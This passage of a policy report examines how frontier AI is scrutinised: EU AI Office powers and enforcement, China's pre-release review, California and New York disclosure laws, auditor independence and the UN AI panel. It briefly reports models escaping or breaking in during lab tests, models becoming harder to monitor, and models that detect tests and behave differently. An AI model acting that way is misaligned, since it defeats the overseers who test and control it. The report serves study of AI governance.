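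These duties are broad, so the EU had independent experts write a Code of Practice to spell them out. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show compliance until a formal European standard exists. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories adopt a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

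*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company outside it. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission that its alternative way of doing so is adequate. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also expect more requests for information than signatories receive.

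### From an alert to a fine

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel's rules require an alert to give reasons and to have the support of at least a simple majority. The Commission can decide not to act on it.

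Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. This power therefore covers a company's conduct as well as its models.

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, to evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code.

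The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for a model's weights, the machines that run it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for the tests. Britain's AISI has to negotiate for the same access, deadlines and speeds. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

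The Commission may also make the provider stop logging what the inspectors do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contract the expert has had with one in at least the previous 12 months. This helps protect the evaluation from conflicts of interest, but it may count against the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, because many of them gained that experience by working with developers.

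Once it has evidence, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask a provider to meet its basic obligations, such as keeping proper documentation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider may instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make binding.

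Under the condition on risk reduction, the AI Office would need an expert evaluation good enough to support its demand before it could force a company to add, for example, a safeguard against biological misuse. Oddly, the text attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving misleading information and refusing access. Christoph describes a lower maximum for the last two, but the current version of Article 101 does not include one. He calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

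To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Since this process could take far longer than the life of a model, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens a case. These can include keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law.

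AI Office evaluations can therefore be binding, unlike AISI's. But the Act does not require the office to approve a model before release, so a developer that has done its own assessment can launch without waiting for the office to test the model.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Between those dates the EU passed amendments called the AI Omnibus, which left the inspection powers and fines for general-purpose models unchanged. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

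The Commission's explainer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, does not present August as a sharp break, since it calls technical conversations with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which those conversations are not enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE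 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not ask every provider about safety because it was already in close contact with some.

By then the AI Office had a harder case. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

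On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

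*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions from the Commission in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after the powers took effect, the AI Office had repeatedly requested information under Article 91 but had announced no Article 92 evaluation, Article 93 measure or fine.

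It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this problem. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, well before it reaches the market. A company could answer that Parliament and the member states wrote the exemption so that laboratories could do dangerous tests without a regulator's permission. If the courts agreed, the EU would have strong powers over released models but weak powers before release, when several of the worst known incidents happened.

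### The AI Office's staff

In the first half of 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules after the disclosures about Mythos. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The office can also turn to the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic offered access to Mythos.

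By August, 71 people worked in the two units most concerned with enforcement, one for compliance and one for the risks of advanced models, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Their work has also grown, because the AI Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

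Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty months after applications had closed, although the safety unit had hired specialists from Google and AISI. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. Christoph cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 staff by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be too high, but the present units have far fewer staff than that.

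### China's review before public release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the regulator. The company tests its own model and sends the results to a provincial office, which passes them to Beijing. Officials may also put questions to the model themselves. In practice, a company cannot launch such a service until its filing is accepted, and several hundred services have completed the process.

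A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also draw at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. In a further test, the model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

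A model that answered 15 of the 300 forbidden questions would still pass. That would be a poor standard for instructions to make a pathogen, where one good answer could be enough, though it may be tolerable for political insults. Because the tests consist of questions and answers, they also do not measure whether a model can take over a network or sabotage its owner's work.

Chinese officials have started to write about such dangers. The introduction to TC260-003 tells providers to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. In September 2025 a standards committee published a second version of China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction in more detail. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since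 January 2026, calls for closer monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but only in general terms.

The review also covers only services that the Chinese public can use, so it does not apply to a model that a company uses for its own research. Publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download does not in itself count as a public service in China either. Still, the review shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its industry from growing. Beijing could replace some of the content questions with tests for hacking or biological misuse, and it already has the legal means to make companies take them.

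### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the European one, so the example model with 500 billion parameters would fall below it. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally differed from SB 53, but later amendments made the two laws much more similar.

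| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Information about their safety protocols |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
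| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law | The attorney general | The attorney general |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer can weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any change. When it reports on a new model, it must state how far outside evaluators were involved, although the law does not require it to use any.

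The law also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who warn the authorities about such risks have legal protection from retaliation.

Neither state has a power like the one in Article 92. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. California can check that the company published the report and followed its framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company made a false or misleading statement. But SB 53 gives no official the right to test the model. If the company used, in good faith, a safety test that was too easy to pass, its report could be complete and truthful but still wrong about the danger.

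An outside audit would help with part of this problem, and California's legislators have tried to require one. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

### Whether legal power produces only paperwork

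Critics of the European approach worry that a regulator with too few experts will collect documents it cannot judge. Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no useful safety information. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Both supporters and sceptics of regulation can make this objection. It has some force because, since August, the AI Office has asked many questions but has not announced a test of its own.

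Christoph argues that companies behave differently when a regulator could check their answers, and points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the law began to apply to them. Those cases produced no fines in the first year, but he says platforms began to take compliance more seriously. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may be having a similar effect, since it demanded more than the two companies had chosen to disclose.

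Even a small inspectorate might matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion would save €50 million by hiding a weakness from the Commission. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the saving if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above about one in 30. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not deter the same company even if it were certain to be caught, though the publicity might.

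The calculation assumes that the company knows about the weakness. The threat of a fine can persuade it to hand over a bad test result or search its records more carefully, but cannot make it report a danger that its own tests missed. To find such a danger, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model itself or appoint experts who could. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts from a standing list without a new selection each time, which would be quicker than hiring them as officials.

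## Keeping the scrutineer independent

The experts on the Commission's standing list may have worked for the companies whose models they would test. Officials can also have reasons to be lenient or harsh, since governments buy AI models, promote them abroad and sometimes quarrel with the companies that make them. A scrutineer is independent only to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings, including its own government, can control them.

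### Five questions about control

Five questions help to show who controls a reviewer: who appoints it, who pays it, who sets the standard, who controls publication, and who can cut off its access.

Anyone who can appoint or dismiss reviewers can choose lenient ones, and a reviewer who needs the next fee or budget may soften a finding to get it. A government could set the standard at a level its favoured company already meets, or hide a bad result. Reviewers also need access, because even a well-paid expert with a secure job cannot test a model that the developer withholds.

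The table applies these questions to four public bodies. The figure for AISI's funding comes from Brundage and colleagues. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the UN panel's donors and argues that the panel has yet to show its independence.

| | UK AISI | US arrangement | EU AI Office | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The British government | The US government | The European Commission | Member states, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
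| Who pays? | The British government, about £66 million a year | The US government, including $10 million a year for the civilian testing centre | The EU | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who sets the standard? | AISI designs its own tests, with no legal pass mark | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA, in secret | EU legislators, with details in a code written by independent experts | Nobody, since the panel does not judge individual models |
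| Who controls publication? | AISI, as part of the government, though developers publish some details | The White House and the agencies | The Commission | The panel, on a timetable tied to the Global Dialogue |
| Who can cut off access? | The developer or the US government | The developer | Nobody lawfully, though a provider could refuse and risk a fine | Nobody, since the panel does not test models |

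AISI and the American testers do not depend on developers for money, but they need continued access. Brundage and colleagues warn that private evaluators in the same position may avoid findings that would annoy a developer. The EU's inspectors have less reason to worry about offending a company because they have a legal right of access.

In the United States, the executive branch appoints the reviewers, pays them, sets the standard and decides what to publish. The NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, an arrangement the Federation of American Scientists objects to.

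### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on keeping scrutineers independent comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

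However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They worked with the regulator to study 473 plants and chose about half at random for four changes.

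- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

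The average fee stayed the same in the second year, but an auditor who dropped from the most accurate group to the least accurate lost a third of it.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, explain the improvement.

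Emissions probably fell partly because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. If the regulator could only have given advice, the reports might have improved without reducing pollution much.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could collect a higher fee without taking any measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

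The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in several ways. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many of their organisations specialise, so a random draw might send experts on deception to assess a biological risk. Gujarat's plants also had to submit an audit by law, whereas a developer outside the EU can usually turn an evaluator away.

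Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a model and give exactly the same copy to a second team, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. However, the engineering colleges were measuring a physical quantity with established methods. Two AI evaluators who ran the same flawed test would agree with each other and could both be wrong, yet they would still earn an accuracy bonus.

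Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. A model that can detect a test poses a similar problem, because it may behave differently while being tested. Examining records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use might be the nearest equivalent to an unannounced visit. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that developers should not choose or pay their own auditors, but it does not show that AI audits would improve by anything like 80%.

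### The Boeing 737 MAX

A public agency with a secure budget and full legal access can still depend on a company if most of the people who understand the product work for that company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people on board died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

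American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays and supervises them. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

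The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review too. If its specialists had known the details, they would probably have noticed that the software could overpower other flight controls, according to a technical review that the FAA commissioned.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software, while federal guidelines assumed pilots would take four seconds. Four of the authorised representatives knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

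In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing managers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, which saved the agency time but made it harder for the representatives to raise concerns. Even when the FAA's own experts objected to a design, FAA managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour, as they did over lightning protection on the 787.

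Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but other investigators found similar problems. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded, according to the news site HSToday, that the arrangement at Boeing did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft after the crashes. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), also from the inspector general, found those processes ineffective, although it covers manufacturing rather than certification.

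Delegation also has a better record than the two crashes suggest. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death, and manufacturers' representatives often did more than 90% of the certification work. The FAA intended delegation for low-risk, well-understood designs, but MCAS was new. Frontier AI evaluators examine new capabilities in almost every model, so delegation would suit much less of their work.

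An AI institute could become just as dependent without formally delegating anything. AISI already relies on developers for versions of models without safeguards, classifier scores and documents about known weaknesses. If an institute lacked the staff to repeat a company's tests, it might begin to accept the company's results, first for one risk and then for others. It could at least state in each report which results came from its own staff and which from the developer. Outsiders would then notice if the developer's share was growing.

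### When the government has a stake

A reviewer can be independent of the developer but still depend on a government. That government may buy the developer's models, promote its exports, rely on it for military work or be in open dispute with it, and more than one of these can be true at once. In 2026, the US government was encouraging its security agencies to adopt the most advanced models while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on their use.

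The Commerce Department has a particularly awkward combination of jobs. It houses the civilian testing centre, promotes American exports and enforces export controls, including the June order against Anthropic. The government lifted that order after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied with the company's security plans, according to Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). Lutnick may have been right about the plans, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was lifted because of security, commercial pressure or politics.

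The dispute may also have affected who ran the testing centre. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job of director within days in April. Сизов relates that unnamed sources told the Washington Post the administration had pushed Burns out because of that earlier job. If this account is accurate, staff at the centre had reason to think that a report favourable to Anthropic could damage their careers.

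Governments are more often tempted to protect a leading domestic company (a "national champion"). A public finding that its model is unsafe could reduce exports and tax revenue, embarrass the ministries that use the model, and help a foreign competitor. The government that publishes the finding suffers most of this harm, while users everywhere benefit from the warning.

The 737 MAX may be an example. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The FAA grounded it within three days of the crash and may have been waiting for better evidence, but it was also judging Boeing, one of the country's most important exporters.

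The American testing centre's last prominent results were about a Chinese rival. One official reason for withholding new models from AISI in September was that the companies were American.

This kind of bias probably affects publication and enforcement more than measurement, because a government that uses a model needs to know the model's faults but gains little by telling the public about them.

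Foreign reviewers have biases too, and a country trying to catch up in AI may be glad to find fault with the leader. A finding is therefore especially credible when it goes against the reviewer's own interest, as when CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. A government that praises a domestic developer's model or criticises a foreign rival's needs to publish more of its data before outsiders can rely on the result.

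### Remedies

Developers could pay for testing through a levy without choosing who received the money. A 0.1% levy on companies with combined revenue of $100 billion a year would raise $100 million for a common pool, ten times the budget of the American testing centre. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who want an accurate estimate of the risks they cover. But insurers care mainly about losses they would have to pay for, and some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. A levy would protect reviewers from political pressure only if the law fixed both the rate and the rules for spending the money. Otherwise, ministers could cut the funding of an institute whose findings they disliked.

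Limits on moving between regulators and companies would make it harder for officials to do favours for a future employer. The usual limit is a cooling-off period, during which a former employee of one side may not work for the other. In a field with so few experts, a long period could exclude many of the people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could do narrow technical jobs within an audit without leading it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. A fixed rule might also have helped Burns, because the administration would have found it harder to treat a past job as disqualifying if the rule allowed it.

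Reviewers can also publish their conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues describe several levels of openness. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the UN's climate panel has a committee review declarations in confidence. Publication helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, but it doesn't change the reviewer's incentives. These disclosures usually cover individuals, while many of the conflicts in 2026 belonged to whole governments. An agency could partly address this by stating in each evaluation whether its government buys the model, has invested in the developer or is in a legal dispute with it.

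Using several reviewers makes it harder for one company or government to suppress a finding. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing or withholding a serious problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 cubed, or 2.7%. But if there is also a 10% chance that a developer or government blocks all three at once, the figure rises to about 12%. Most of that risk comes from the shared block, so a fourth reviewer whom the same party could block would add little. The reviewers would need different funders and, ideally, separate legal rights of access. Each additional team increases the cost and the number of people who might leak or steal the model.

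Finally, a government could license private auditors and supervise their work, as the United States does in company accounting. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. The government would give final approval to the body's standards and could withdraw an auditor's licence.

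If auditors outside government tested individual models, they could recruit and change their methods faster than most government offices can. Officials would also have fewer chances to favour or punish a developer, because they would not do the testing themselves.

A serious weakness of the accounting system, however, is that companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not include this rule. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, even though the board had existed for several years, which suggests that supervision alone was not enough.

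The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if the client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and earned the same from each, would get about 11% of its income from every client, which is above the lower limit. Auditors could reduce this dependence by taking other kinds of work, as long as they did not sell advice to the companies they audited.

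An AI board could avoid much of this by following Gujarat's example. It could assign a qualified auditor to each developer, pay the auditor from a levy and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The law would also have to give auditors access. Where it did not, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors follow established accounting practice and draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason.

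The government would probably still appoint the board. The law could make political interference harder by giving members fixed terms and allowing their dismissal only for stated causes that a court could review. Without these protections, a president who wanted to help or punish a developer could replace the people who license its auditors.

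## What the United Nations can do now

No single government chooses the experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI, so no one government can replace them the way a president might replace the head of a national institute. But the panel has no power to demand a company's data, test its models or inspect its offices. The UN's other new AI body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting and doesn't have these powers either.

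### The founding resolution

Both bodies come from UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to General Assembly records.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies and other interested groups |
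| Task | Summarise and analyse existing research | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Meetings | As the panel decides, with up to two briefings a year to the General Assembly | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Output | One report a year, plus briefs on particular topics | A summary by the two co-chairs |

Both deal only with civilian AI. That boundary is awkward for frontier models, because a bank and an army can use the same model to look for software flaws.

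The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel will not set rules or enforce standards (Global Issues, *Putting humans at the centre*, 2026). It can report that few outsiders can test unreleased models, but it can't tell governments to require such tests.

This limit came up at the launch of the panel's first report on 1 July 2026, when a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said prescriptions would come at the Dialogue the following week. But the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and its co-chairs' summary is not binding.

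The panel is restricted to existing research, so testing an unreleased model would arguably go beyond its task, even if a company offered one. Members may consult outside experts informally and read what developers and national institutes publish, so they can learn a good deal from Britain's AISI but almost nothing from the NSA.

### Members, votes and money

The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them. Guterres said in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that an open call drew more than 2,600 applications. Three UN organisations reviewed the candidates. The resolution rules out UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

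The Assembly usually approves such lists without a recorded vote, but the United States requested one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

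The American objection was much broader. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, a US official also complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent and said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no authority over any company or state. The complaint about transparency is stronger because, although the UN named the organisations that reviewed the candidates, the public could not see why they preferred one candidate to another.

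The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own and told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources. It also encouraged voluntary contributions, provided they were made public. When a reporter pointed out in February that the UN was running out of money, Guterres said he was sure funding could be found. Three governments and a private fund then provided money or help in kind. The panel says it could not have done its work without them.

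### The July report as a piece of scrutiny

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce its preliminary report. Members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. They drew on academic papers, statistics, news reports and documents from the developers.

The finding that safety assurance depends largely on "developer goodwill" is the most important one for outside scrutiny. The United Nations panel cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, so the finding repeats an earlier judgement and is not based on a new investigation. It now has wider backing, from a group that includes American, Chinese and Russian experts, though how much wider is a little unclear. Ressa described the panel's report as the minimum that all the members agreed on, but its disclaimer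 describes a "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point.

The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including the tools a model can reach, its surroundings and the people who use it. A bank that connects a model to its payment system, for example, may have built a system that neither the developer nor a government institute has tested. The panel therefore wants measurement to continue after release, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models while protecting privacy. Developers may be unable to see how people use models that anyone can download.

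In its chapter on governance, the panel counts more than 40 types of instrument, from laws and technical standards to companies' voluntary commitments. Most operate at company level, and few include any measure of whether they work in the real world. Some measure only inputs. For example, a developer might count the hours its staff spend on safety training without checking whether the number of incidents falls. The panel warns that governance without effective measurement may become symbolic.

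This also weakens the case for independent evaluation somewhat. The panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test, but it admits in its closing chapter that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments "remains thin". It has good grounds for saying that developers' claims lack outside checks, but much less evidence about how far such checks would reduce harm.

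The panel could not check any individual company's safety claim. For instance, it reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, citing the developers' own frameworks. To find out whether a company had measured a model properly against its threshold, the panel would have needed test records that it had no right to see.

The panel also says little about whether AI would help private groups make biological weapons, a risk it calls poorly understood. It considers any military aspects of that question outside its mandate.

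An annual report will always be somewhat out of date. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about three to eight times between annual reports (2^(12/7) to 2^(12/4)). The panel can publish briefs in between, but Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these get less scientific scrutiny than the main report.

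### The critics and the climate panel

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of the panel so far. They were not opponents of the idea, as one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Their first complaint is about undisclosed interests. The panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts throughout their terms but does not require the disclosures to be public. Guterres told the first meeting that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep the panel's advice impartial (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), but outsiders cannot judge how well they work. By Oweke's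 count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. That is a small minority, and the panel needs some members who know the industry, but readers should be able to find out whether those four helped write the passages about their employers.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel faults developers for assessing themselves and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is partly unavoidable, since the panel may use only existing research and developers produce much of it. The objection applies less to the panel's main chart of AI progress, which uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, and to its figures on task length, which come from METR. Both groups are outside the companies, though they still need access to the companies' models. The panel could have marked which findings came from developers alone,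 as an institute could do in its own test reports.

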